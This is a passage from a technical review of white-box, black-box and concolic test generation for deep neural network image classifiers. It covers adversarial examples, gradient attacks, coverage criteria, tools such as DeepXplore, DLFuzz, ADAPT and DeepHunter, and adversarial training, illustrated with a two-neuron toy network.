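# White-box, black-box and concolic testing of deep neural networks: generating adversarial samples and training on them

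## Adversarial examples, test generation and adversarial training

A deep neural network computes its answers from numbers fitted to data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules written by people. Deep neural networks classify images, help steer cars and read medical scans, and software engineers have tried to test them much as they test other programs. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) review 89 papers and trace the earliest work on coverage-guided testing to 2017. Testing tools generate new inputs automatically, mostly by altering inputs that a network already gets right, and search for alterations that make its answer wrong. White-box tools use the network's internals, black-box tools use only its outputs, and concolic ("concrete" plus "symbolic") tools alternate between running the network on an actual input and solving constraints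 to find the next one. Some developers also add the failing inputs to the training data and retrain the network, hoping to make it harder to fool.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a barely visible change to an image could make a good classifier mislabel it. They named the altered images adversarial examples, and made one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied.

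### The classifier, and a toy version of it

A feedforward classifier passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (its bias), and applies an activation function to the result. The most popular activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(0, u), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is "on" in the first case and "off" in the second. The output layer holds one score per label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score.

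A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show most of what matters:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

score A = h1

score B = 2·h2 + 0.25

For the input (0.6, 0.3), the first sum is 0.3, so h1 is on, and the second is −0.1, so h2 is off. Score A is 0.30 and score B is 0.25, so the network outputs A. If A is correct, a testing tool can use (0.6, 0.3) as a seed input, the starting point from which it makes new inputs.

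The activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on and which are off, here (on, off). While the pattern stays the same, each ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero, so the whole network is a linear function. Near the seed, score A is x1 − x2 and score B is a constant. The answer stays A as long as x1 − x2 is above 0.25, and the seed exceeds that threshold by only 0.05.

### How large a change counts as small

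Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three distances in common use. L0 counts the coordinates that differ, which in an image are the altered pixels. L2 is Euclidean distance, which can stay small when many pixels change a little. L-infinity is the largest change to any single coordinate. A perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the most that a tool may change an input under the chosen distance. With an L-infinity budget, every pixel may change by up to ε.

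Which of two changes is smaller can depend on the distance measure. In the toy network, lowering x1 from 0.6 to 0.54 and leaving x2 unchanged reduces score A to 0.24 and changes the label to B. This change has an L0 distance of 1 and an L-infinity distance of 0.06. Moving both inputs by 0.03, to (0.57, 0.33), also reduces score A to 0.24, but it has an L0 distance of 2 and an L-infinity distance of 0.03. A rate of adversarial examples therefore means little without the distance measure and budget used to obtain it.

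*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes are enough. A neuron's sum is a dot product of weights and inputs. If an attacker shifts each of n inputs by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The L-infinity distance stays at ε however large n is. The toy network has n = 2 and weights of size 1 in h1, so a shift of 0.03 per input moves h1 by 0.06. An image has hundreds or thousands of inputs, so the same shift per pixel can add up to a large change in the sum.

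The effects of random changes mostly cancel out. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, until people could hardly read the images, and a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with about a sixteenth of the noise's spread reduced accuracy to zero on the networks they targeted. Testing therefore needs test generators, which are programs that deliberately search for failures.

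### Who decides that an answer is wrong

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered version of an input that the network and a human label alike. The altered input lies within a stated distance of the original, and the network labels it differently even though the human would still give it the original label.

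The middle condition takes the most work to check, because a person must look at each generated input and a tool may produce thousands. Guo and colleagues call labelling test data costly and labour-intensive. Testing tools therefore replace the person with a test oracle, a rule that decides automatically whether the network's answer counts as wrong. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) use a typical oracle in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*. They start from a set of inputs whose labels they assume to be correct, such as the training data. A generated input is valid if it lies within distance b of some member of that set. It fails the test if the network labels it differently from the nearest member. With b = 0.03 under L-infinity and the toy seed as the only labelled input, (0.57, 0.33) is valid and fails.

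Such an oracle assumes that a small change keeps the true label. Szegedy and colleagues defended this assumption by arguing that imperceptible changes to an image do not normally alter what it shows. Goodfellow and colleagues argued more precisely that digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, and so discard any difference below 1/255 of the full range. If the change to every pixel is smaller than that, a classifier has no good reason to respond to it.

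In practice, budgets are often far larger than 1/255. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 on MNIST, about sixty times as much, and justified it differently, arguing that people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white. Sun and colleagues accepted L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, or L0 changes of up to 100 pixels. At that size, the assumption depends on a judgement about the particular data, and Carlini and Wagner say that no distance measures human perception perfectly.

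An oracle that copies the label of the nearest original image also misses errors in which the image's meaning changes but the model's answer does not. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes an attack that produces such errors in MNIST models. Against models trained to resist small changes, including some with a mathematical guarantee, the attack could reduce accuracy on the images' true meaning to the level of random guessing.

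### What a generator may read

Security researchers sort attacks by what the attacker knows. Vassilev's slides for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology list white-box, gray-box and black-box knowledge. A white-box test generator uses the network's weights, usually through gradients. A gray-box generator reads the activations of internal neurons as the network runs, but does not use weights or gradients. A black-box generator submits inputs and sees only the output scores or the label. An attacker limited to queries can still use white-box methods indirectly. Carlini and Wagner point to earlier work in which such an attacker trained a substitute network, attacked it with full knowledge, and used the resulting adversarial examples against the original network.

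The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Huang and colleagues class DeepHunter as grey-box because it is a fuzzer, a tool that randomly mutates many inputs and uses measurements of the network's internal activity to guide the process. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) treats the same tool as part of white-box testing. This follows the software engineering convention, in which "white-box" covers any test derived from the implementation, including tests chosen to raise a coverage criterion (a measure of how much of the internal behaviour the tests have exercised). From here on, the terms have the narrower meanings given above.

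The word "concolic" describes a way of searching, not a level of access to the network. In the method of Sun and colleagues, the tool first runs the network on existing inputs and picks the one that comes closest to triggering an untested behaviour, such as switching on a neuron that no input has switched on. It then writes the target activation pattern as linear constraints and has a solver find the nearest input that satisfies them. Each constraint contains the network's weights and biases. For example, to find an input that turns on h2 in the toy network, the tool needs the formula x1 + x2 − 1, on which h2 depends. This kind of concolic testing therefore needs at least as much access as a gradient attack does.

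*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses one coverage criterion with two test generators. One is concolic and uses linear programming, which is efficient for small and medium-sized networks, while the other follows gradients and can handle large ones. Both have the same access to the network and the same goal, and they differ only in how they search. Access and search method can therefore vary separately, so when a concolic tool and a black-box tool give different results, either could be responsible.

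### Gradient attacks

Most white-box generators start from the loss L(θ, x, y), which training reduces. The loss is high when a network with weights θ gives the correct label y a poor score on input x. An attack uses backpropagation, as training does, but computes how the loss changes with the input rather than the weights. It then changes the input to increase the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes one step and uses the whole budget on every coordinate:

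x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

At the toy seed, the loss rises when x1 falls or x2 rises, so the signs of its gradient are (−1, +1). A step with ε = 0.03 gives (0.57, 0.33), the same failing input found earlier. Any ε above 0.025 is enough to cause a failure.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α, and after each one brings the input back inside the budget:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

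Here Π is the projection, which for an L-infinity budget clips each coordinate to within ε of its original value. On the toy network, three steps of 0.01 reach the same point as one FGSM step of 0.03, because no neuron switches between active and inactive along the way and the gradient signs never change. On a real network neurons do switch, and PGD can adjust its direction because it recomputes the gradient at each step, while FGSM uses only the gradient at the original input.

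PGD can still stop at a local maximum of the loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were similar, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, and PGD became a standard benchmark. Their evidence is experimental, and they acknowledge that there may be isolated points with higher loss that gradient methods rarely find.

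The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the size of the change to the input plus a weighted penalty, with no fixed limit on that size. The penalty stays positive until the network outputs the wrong label the attacker chose. The attack also searches for the smallest penalty weight with which it still succeeds.

### Two ways to train on the results

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as a min–max problem:

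min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is an attack that searches within the budget for the change δ that gives the current network the highest loss. In practice, PGD approximates this search. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these worst losses (E is the average over the data). The two parts alternate, so every training step includes an attack on the latest weights. Each x + δ keeps the correct label y, so training relies on the same assumption as the oracle, that small changes to an input don't change its correct label.

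Earlier versions also generated new adversarial examples during training. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of them and continually replaced part of it. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean inputs and the loss on fresh FGSM inputs, which reduced an MNIST network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on random noise of the same size, which left the error between 86% and 91%, so the gain came from the direction of the changes. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget. Mądry and colleagues used PGD in the inner part, and their best networks reached a robust accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

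Retraining on generated tests is a different procedure. Yan and colleagues compare it to fixing bugs: a generator finds failing inputs, the developers add them to the training data, and retraining produces a new version of the network. In the notation above, the generator produces a set T by attacking the original weights, and training then minimises the ordinary loss over the old data and T together, with no inner maximum. T stays fixed as the weights change, and the procedure does not search for failures that the new weights may have. Because the search happens only once, retraining takes much less computation and can use any generator, including a concolic one far too slow to run inside every training step.

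Descriptions of the two often don't distinguish them. Huang and colleagues, for example, introduce adversarial training as "retraining the model on adversarial examples", which fits both. To know which one an experiment used, readers have to check whether the examples were generated once or regenerated as the weights changed.

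## White-box generators and their authors' experiments

A gradient attack searches near one input for another that the network gets wrong, but it doesn't measure how much of the network remains untested. For ordinary programs, engineers estimate this with code coverage, the share of lines or branches that at least one test runs. If a bug is in a branch that runs only when the input equals one particular number, random tests will almost never reach it, but the coverage report will list the branch as untested.

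In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) applied this reasoning to neural networks. A neuron transforms the output of earlier neurons, much as a program statement does with earlier statements, so they treated neurons as the parts that a set of tests should reach. In their example, a classifier of faces and cars has one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. If the network answers "car" when both respond, only something like a picture of a clown will expose the mistake, and an ordinary test set may not contain one.

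The share of code lines run does not measure how thoroughly a network has been tested, because a network runs the same code on nearly every input. In an experiment on 15 networks, ten random inputs ran every line of the Python code but raised at most 34% of any network's neurons above an output of 0.75.

### Coverage criteria

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold t. For a test set T and a set of neurons N,

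NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

(The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all x", but the text around it and the experiments follow the version above.)

In the toy network with t = 0, the seed (0.6, 0.3) activates h1 but not h2, so its neuron coverage is 50%. The input (0.9, 0.5) activates both neurons and brings coverage to 100%. The adversarial example (0.57, 0.33) activates only h1, as the seed does, so it adds no coverage.

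The share of neurons that a test set covers depends on the network. With t = 0.75, the 10,000 MNIST test images covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three small digit classifiers, while the test set for a PDF malware detector covered 100%. As evidence that neurons represent something like rules, Pei and colleagues compared pairs of digits in a network with 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, and images of different digits shared 46. This result supports a link between activations and classes, but it is weaker evidence that errors go undetected when tests leave neurons inactive.

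Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, wanted finer measurements than on or off. They first run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest output of each neuron n, low(n) and high(n). They then divide that range into k equal sections. The k-multisection neuron coverage is the share of all these sections that the tests reach:

KMNC(T, k) = Σ over n of (number of n's sections that T reaches) / (k · |N|)

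Outputs outside the training range fall into what they call corner-case regions, of which each neuron has two. Upper(T) is the set of neurons that some test pushes above high(n), and Lower(T) is the set that some test pushes below low(n). Neuron boundary coverage is

NBC(T) = (|Upper(T)| + |Lower(T)|) / (2 · |N|)

Later experiments use two related criteria. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper regions, and top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer for at least one test.

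Suppose that both toy neurons range from 0 to 1 on the training data, and that k = 4. The seed gives h1 = 0.30 and h2 = 0, which covers two of the eight sections, or 25%. The adversarial example gives h1 = 0.24, which falls in a new section and raises coverage to 37.5%. Multisection coverage therefore detects a difference that neuron coverage does not. Boundary coverage stays at zero and can never exceed 50% on this network, because a ReLU has no outputs below 0.

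To test whether the criteria are sensitive to errors, Ma and colleagues used three LeNet digit classifiers and two large networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They measured coverage on ordinary test images, then again after adding an equal number of adversarial examples. On LeNet-4, an attack that changes a few influential pixels raised multisection coverage (k = 10,000) from 39.7% to 52.3% and boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%. On ResNet-50, an iterated version of FGSM raised boundary coverage from 4.1% to 11.5%.

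Some or all of the increase in coverage may come from the larger test set. The MNIST comparison sets 20,000 inputs against 10,000, and adding inputs can never lower coverage. A control group with 10,000 more ordinary images would have shown how much of the increase came from size alone. On the large VGG-19 network, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which makes especially small changes, raised boundary coverage only from 2.8% to 2.9%, whereas FGSM raised it to 8.7%. Boundary coverage therefore seems to respond to the size of the change to an input at least as much as to the presence of an error. Later studies took up this doubt and several others.

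Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, object to counting neurons at all, because a count gives little information about which individual inputs are worth testing. Under k-multisection coverage, for example, one input reaches at most one section per neuron, so no input can score above 1/k. The count also doesn't record how far a neuron's output went beyond the training range.

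Their alternative, surprise adequacy, compares a new input's activation trace (the list of its neuron outputs) with the traces of the training data. The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training traces cluster around the new one and takes the negative logarithm of that density, so a rarer trace gets a higher score. The distance-based version is a ratio:

DSA(x) = dist_a / dist_b

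Here dist_a is the distance from x's trace to the nearest training trace that the network puts in the same class as x, and dist_b is the distance from that neighbour to the nearest training trace in any other class. Suppose the toy training set contains the seed, with trace (0.30, 0) and label A, and one other input, with trace (0.20, 0) and label B. The adversarial example has trace (0.24, 0) and predicted label B, so dist_a is 0.04, dist_b is 0.10 and its surprise is 0.4.

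Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise scores from 0 to a chosen limit into equal buckets and measures the share that contain at least one input from the test set. The limit is needed because surprise scores have no natural maximum. A photograph of a traffic sign would have a very high surprise score for an animal classifier but be useless as a test. Kim and colleagues therefore want inputs that range from familiar to quite unfamiliar, rather than simply the most surprising ones.

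### DeepXplore and disagreement between networks

DeepXplore, the tool that introduced neuron coverage, needs no labels because it compares several networks trained separately for the same task and looks for inputs on which they disagree. If one driving network steers left and the others steer right on the same image, at least one of them is probably wrong. Software engineers call this differential testing and had already used it on compilers and PDF viewers.

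The search starts from an unlabelled seed x that all the networks put in the same class c. The tool picks one network at random, F_j, and tries to make it abandon c while the others keep it. It also picks a neuron n that no test has activated so far and tries to raise its output f_n(x). Gradient ascent increases both together:

obj(x) = Σ over k ≠ j of F_k(x)[c] − λ1 · F_j(x)[c] + λ2 · f_n(x)

F_k(x)[c] is the confidence of network k that x belongs to class c. A larger λ1 puts more weight on lowering F_j's confidence in c, and a larger λ2 puts more weight on coverage. The tool computes the gradient of this objective with respect to the input, adjusts the gradient to satisfy the constraints below, and takes a step. It repeats this until F_j's prediction differs from the others', then saves the input and updates its record of activated neurons. It cycles through the seeds in this way until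 coverage reaches a target.

DeepXplore restricts the kind of change it makes to an input rather than setting a perturbation budget. Under the lighting constraint, it brightens or darkens every pixel by the same amount, depending on the sign of the average gradient. One occlusion constraint confines the changes to a single rectangle, placed anywhere in the image, to imitate an obstructed camera. Another allows the tool only to darken small patches, to imitate dirt on a lens. For Android apps, the tool may add entries to the manifest (the file that lists an app's components and permissions) but may not remove any, so the app keeps working.

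Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five data sets, with 2,000 random seeds per run. They used the lighting constraint for images in these runs.

| Data | Networks | Inputs found that cause disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| ImageNet photographs | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
| Driving video | three variants of Nvidia's DAVE-2 | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
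| PDF files, benign or malicious | three fully connected networks | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
| Android apps, benign or malicious | three fully connected networks | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

The search ran on a laptop with a consumer graphics card. The researchers report an average of one failing input per second, though on the Android networks the first one took about six to eight seconds. DeepXplore's inputs covered on average 34.4% more neurons than the same number of random test images and 33.2% more than the same number of adversarial examples. This lead was to be expected, since DeepXplore explicitly maximises neuron coverage and the other two methods do not.

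In a more informative experiment, Pei and colleagues ran the tool on MNIST three times without the coverage term (λ2 = 0) and three times with it (λ2 = 1). The term raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of failing inputs each time, for instance from 871 to 776. It also increased "diversity", from 237.9 to 283.3 in the first pair of runs and from 170.8 to 182.7 in the last. Pei and colleagues argue that the greater diversity is worth finding fewer failing inputs, because anyone can inflate a count by making tiny changes to one failing image. But their diversity score is the average L1 distance (the sum of absolute pixel changes) between the failing inputs and their seed, so a set of near-identical images far from the seed would also score well.

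The tool also has the limits of differential testing. It cannot detect a mistake that all the networks share. It has difficulty finding disagreements between nearly identical networks. When the training sets of two LeNet-1 copies differed by one image out of 60,000, it found no disagreement within 1,000 steps, and when they differed by 10,000 images, it needed 257 steps on average. A disagreement also does not show which network is wrong. When the researchers retrained networks on the failing inputs, they used the majority's answer as the label.

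### DLFuzz and the same search on one network

*DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) tests a network without needing other networks for the same task, which can be difficult to find. It compares the network's label for a slightly changed image with its label for the original, and counts a difference as a failure. This is a version of the distance-based oracle that uses the network's own label for the original image instead of a human label.

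The objective changes accordingly. DLFuzz takes the k labels that rank just below the current label c, adds up their confidences, subtracts the confidence in c, and adds the outputs of m chosen neurons:

obj(x) = Σ c_i − c + λ · Σ n_i

By default, k is 4 and m is 10. The tool has four rules for choosing neurons, which select those that past tests activated often, those that past tests activated rarely, those with large weights, and those close to the activation threshold. It applies each gradient three times. It keeps an intermediate image as a seed for further changes if the image adds enough coverage and stays within an L2 distance of 0.02, so one original can lead to several failures.

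The toy network has only one other label, so without the coverage term the objective is B − A. Its gradient at the seed is (−1, +1), and a sign step of 0.03 leads to the same point as the FGSM step, (0.57, 0.33), where A = 0.24 and B = 0.25.

Adding h2 as a target neuron shows how the two aims can conflict. The neuron is off at the seed, so its gradient is zero and the coverage term has no effect. If the tool uses the sum before the ReLU instead, that sum grows in the direction (+1, +1), and the full gradient becomes (λ − 1, λ + 1). For λ below 1, the signs are unchanged and the step is the same as before. For λ above 1, both signs are positive, and the search takes three steps of 0.03 to reach a failure, at (0.69, 0.39), where A = 0.30 and B = 0.41. That failure is three times as far from the seed, but it switches on h2. DeepXplore's experiment with λ2 showed the same trade-off on real networks,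 with more coverage, larger changes and fewer failures.

Guo, Jiang and colleagues compared DLFuzz with DeepXplore on DeepXplore's six MNIST and ImageNet networks, using 20 random images for each. They reported that DLFuzz generated 338.59% more adversarial examples, with 89.82% smaller perturbations, and reached 2.86% higher neuron coverage. It also took 20.11% less time per adversarial example on average, but 59.42% more on ResNet-50, which has 94,056 neurons. The researchers inspected all 366 adversarial examples they generated and found none whose content had changed.

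Much of the difference in counts comes from how each tool handles a seed. DeepXplore moves on from a seed as soon as the networks disagree, so one pass over 20 images can produce at most 20 failing inputs. On MNIST it produced all 20, one for each seed. DLFuzz can record several per image and recorded 47 on LeNet-1, so its 135% advantage there comes from finding more failures per seed. DeepXplore's time per input is also identical for all three networks in each data set, which suggests that the comparison is between one joint DeepXplore run and three separate DLFuzz runs.

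The tools' perturbation sizes differ because their aims differ. Pei and colleagues wanted visible but realistic changes, such as a darker road, and considered the need to stay imperceptible a weakness of adversarial examples. DLFuzz is designed to make imperceptible changes. The average L2 distances on MNIST, 8.26 for DeepXplore and 0.28 for DLFuzz on LeNet-1, confirm that each tool does what its designers intended. DLFuzz's 0.02 limit determines only which images stay in the seed list. Its published algorithm records a label change at any distance, so the MNIST average can be far above the limit.

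The coverage gain is the closest to a like-for-like comparison, since both tools try to raise neuron coverage. However, the gain is small and was measured on 20 images per network. Guo, Jiang and colleagues also tried many combinations of settings for DLFuzz before choosing the defaults, but describe no similar search for DeepXplore.

This comparison, run by the tool's own designers, shows that failures can be found automatically with a single network, that the search takes seconds per failure on a desktop-class machine, and that the resulting images can look unchanged to the people who checked them. It cannot rank the tools for other networks or aims, because the designers chose the measure of success and knew their own tool best. A ranking would need equal time, equal tuning, the same limits on the changes and a measure that neither tool was built to maximise.

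### ADAPT and learning which neurons to target

Lee, Cha and colleagues (2020) met some of those conditions in *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy*, though they too were testing their own tool. They noticed that DLFuzz did well on some networks and coverage criteria but worse than random neuron selection on others. They argued that this happened because no fixed rule for choosing neurons suits every network. Their tool, ADAPT, learns a rule while it tests.

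ADAPT describes each neuron by 29 yes-or-no features. Some are permanent, such as lying in the last quarter of the layers or having weights in the top 10%. Others change during testing, such as never having been active. A selection rule p is a list of 29 numbers between −1 and 1, and a neuron's score is

score(n) = F(n) · p

where F(n) is the neuron's list of features, written as zeros and ones. The tool selects the ten neurons with the highest scores and changes the input to increase their outputs. The published algorithm has no term for wrong answers at all, so the failures are a by-product of the search for coverage.

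ADAPT learns its rules by a process much like breeding. It starts with 100 random rules, tries each one and records which neurons it covered. From the 300 latest records it selects up to 50 good rules, favouring a small group that together cover as many neurons as possible. It then makes 100 new rules from these. Each number in a new rule is taken at random from one of two parent rules, with a little noise added. The cycle repeats until time runs out.

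The researchers compared ADAPT with other tools on LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, using 20 MNIST images per model and 10 minutes per image, and on VGG-19 and ResNet-50, using 10 ImageNet images per model and an hour per image. Every tool had the same time limit, which for ADAPT included its learning time, and kept its changes within an average L2 distance of 0.05. On VGG-19, ADAPT reached 67.8% neuron coverage. The next-best tool, a version of DLFuzz that rotates among three selection rules, reached 49.5%. Averaged over all the experiments, ADAPT found 4.9 times as many adversarial examples as the other tools and 6.4 times as many distinct wrong labels.

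They also counted the seeds from which each tool found a failure, and this makes their results far more useful than a bare total. For VGG-19 under neuron coverage, the figures were:

| Tool or selection rule | Adversarial examples per image | Distinct wrong labels, all images | Seeds with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 5,301.0 | 265 | 10 of 10 |
| DLFuzz, best single rule | 4,713.2 | 9 | 8 of 10 |
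| DLFuzz, rotating rules | 2,131.0 | 100 | 9 of 10 |
| Random neurons | 1,135.0 | 56 | 6 of 10 |
| DeepXplore's rule | 695.4 | 25 | 5 of 10 |
| TensorFuzz | 0.0 | 0 | 0 of 10 |

DLFuzz's best rule produced almost as many adversarial examples as ADAPT but only 9 distinct wrong labels. The rule keeps choosing the neurons that are already most active, and since these hardly change, it keeps producing the same kind of image. With top-k coverage on LeNet-4, DLFuzz produced the most adversarial examples of any tool, 1,079.7 per image, but all of them came from one seed and had the same wrong label. A result such as "338.59% more" could include the same repetition, because DLFuzz's designers did not report distinct labels.

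ADAPT's lead is narrower on ResNet-50. Under neuron coverage, it found 15 distinct labels from 5 of the 10 seeds, while the rotating version of DLFuzz found 11 labels from 6 seeds and random selection found 10 labels from 5 seeds. Lee and colleagues also tested a much reduced version of DeepXplore. They ran it on one network with labelled images, which keeps its rule of targeting inactive neurons but removes the disagreement between networks that the original relies on. Their results therefore compare ways of choosing neurons and are weaker evidence about the original tools.

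The rules ADAPT learned offer some clues about why neuron selection matters. On three of the four networks, it learned to favour neurons in the last quarter of the layers, and on both LeNets it avoided the neurons that were active most often. In DLFuzz's experiments, the opposite rule, which selects the most often active neurons, had worked slightly better than DLFuzz's other rules.

Later designers mostly kept DeepXplore's formula and replaced its parts. In their survey of coverage-guided testing, Guo and colleagues list 15 gradient-based generators from 2017 to 2024. Twelve of them optimise two or more aims together, usually causing wrong answers and increasing some form of coverage. One generator replaces single neurons with regions of neurons that behaved alike in training. Another adds a term from a generative model to keep new inputs close to the training distribution.

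### DeepHunter and grey-box fuzzing

Gradients take a lot of computation on large networks. A fuzzer can work without them by making random changes and using coverage only to decide which ones to keep. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) adapted this method from tools that have found thousands of bugs in ordinary software.

DeepHunter holds its images in batches, because a network can process many at once. It picks a batch, preferring those it has used least, and applies random transformations to a sample of the images. Four transformations change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise) and four move the pixels (translation, scaling, shearing and rotation). If the network's label for an image changes, the tool records a failure and sets the image aside. The images that still get the original label form a new batch. The tool keeps this batch only if it increases coverage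 under the chosen criterion, and can then transform it again, so small changes can build up over many rounds.

To keep images recognisable, DeepHunter moves the pixels of an image at most once. Changes to pixel values may accumulate within limits. If fewer than a fraction α of the pixels have changed, each may change by any amount. Otherwise, no pixel may change by more than a fraction β of the full range. The tool measures these changes from the moved image, because a pixel-by-pixel comparison with the original would make little sense after a rotation.

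Brightening works on the toy network too. Adding 0.06 to both inputs gives (0.66, 0.36). Score A stays at 0.30 and score B rises to 0.29, so the label is still A, but h2 has switched on and neuron coverage has risen from 50% to 100%. Because coverage rose, the fuzzer keeps this input, which is closer to a label change, without using a gradient to find the direction. If its next random change adds another 0.01 to both inputs, B reaches 0.33 and the label changes.

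Xie, Ma and colleagues ran the fuzzer for 24 hours on each of seven networks, once with each of six criteria. They started from 1,000 correctly classified images for each MNIST and CIFAR-10 network and 500 for each ImageNet network. Average multisection coverage rose from 28.8% to 75.8% and boundary coverage from 0.4% to 10.8%, while neuron coverage rose only from 28.3% to 33.9%.

The number of failures depended heavily on the coverage criterion used to choose which images to keep. With neuron coverage, the fuzzer found about 14,500 failing images on the three small LeNets and 5,000 on the four larger networks. With multisection coverage, it found about 2,400 on the LeNets and 32,200 on the larger networks. On ResNet-20, the fuzzer found no failures with neuron coverage. Coverage stopped rising after 24 batches, so the fuzzer kept no new images and could only apply one cautious change at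 a time to those it already had, which was rarely enough to alter the label.

The ResNet-20 result suggests that coverage may help mainly by letting changes accumulate, regardless of what it measures about the network. The 2018 experiments cannot settle this because every run used a coverage criterion. *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, by Xie, Chen and colleagues, includes a run without one. On LeNet-4, with 500 starting images and 2,000 rounds, random testing found 390 failures, while testing guided by each of five coverage criteria found between 1,124 (multisection) and 2,096 (neuron coverage).

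That is a clear advantage for guidance on one small network, but the researchers do not say whether the random run also kept its changed images for further rounds. If it did not, its failures had to come from single changes, and the comparison does not separate the effect of coverage from the effect of accumulating changes. The rule for picking the next image mattered about as much as the criterion. Under neuron coverage, picking uniformly at random from the queue found 2,030 failures, almost as many as preferring the least-used images, while TensorFuzz's rule of returning to the newest images found 680.

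## Black-box generators and their authors' experiments

Like DeepHunter, a black-box generator doesn't use gradients, but it doesn't use activations either. If the network returns a score for every label, the generator can still use those scores to check whether a change brought the input closer to failure, even when the label stayed the same.

In the toy network, the quantity to watch is the margin, score A minus score B, which is 0.05 at the seed (0.6, 0.3). A simple search changes one input at a time and keeps any change that reduces the margin:

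| Query | Input | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.63, 0.30) | 0.08 | worse, discard |
| 2 | (0.57, 0.30) | 0.02 | better, keep |
| 3 | (0.57, 0.33) | −0.01 | label changes to B |

After querying the seed, the black-box method takes three more queries to reach the same failing input that FGSM reached with one gradient. The extra queries hardly matter with two input coordinates. But an image can have thousands of coordinates, each needing one or two queries, while backpropagation computes the effect of all of them in one pass.

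If the network returned only labels, the first two outputs would both be A, giving the search no basis for choosing between the two directions. A label-only generator needs some other guide, such as the image's visible features or a model of realistic images.

### When a tester gives up access

An outside attacker can only query the network. A tester who owns the network can use gradients and usually should, since in one experiment described below a gradient attack took 0.1 seconds per image and a black-box method took 17 seconds. But sometimes a tester can't use the network's internals.

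A tester may be unable to see inside a network because it belongs to someone else. In *Black-box Adversarial Sample Generation Based on Differential Evolution*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020) cite the paid services of Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, which hide the network from their customers. The software that runs the network may also hide its internals. In *DiffGAN*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) note that TensorFlow Lite and ONNX, two common tools for running compressed models, typically return only the final output. A developer can therefore have full access to the original network but not to the compressed version that customers use.

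A third case is a system with no useful gradient. Suppose another program rounds each toy input to one decimal place before the network receives it. The gradient with respect to the raw input is then zero almost everywhere, so FGSM has no direction to follow. A query at (0.54, 0.30) still works, because the program rounds it to (0.5, 0.3) and the label changes to B. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) gives this as an advantage of evolutionary search, which needs only the system's output.

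### Image features and a two-player game

Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, choose pixels by what stands out in the image. Their tool first runs SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), a computer-vision algorithm that finds distinctive light and dark areas, called keypoints, and records the position, size and strength of each. It places a bell curve over each keypoint, wider for larger keypoints, and weights the curves by strength. Together the curves give every pixel a probability, which is highest near strong keypoints and is computed without querying the network.

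The search is a game for two players. Player I picks a keypoint, and player II picks pixels around it and raises or lowers them by a fixed amount τ. The players take turns until the network gives the wrong label or the image is further than a distance d from the original. The reward is 1 divided by the final distance, so the best play leads to the nearest adversarial example. Player II can cooperate, oppose player I or move at random. In the experiments, player II cooperates and sets one pixel per turn to its lowest or highest possible value. The game doesn't need the network's scores, since the reward depends only on the label and the distance.

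The number of possible games is roughly 1,000^20 for small images and 50,000^100 for ImageNet photographs, so the tool explores a small part of them with Monte Carlo tree search:

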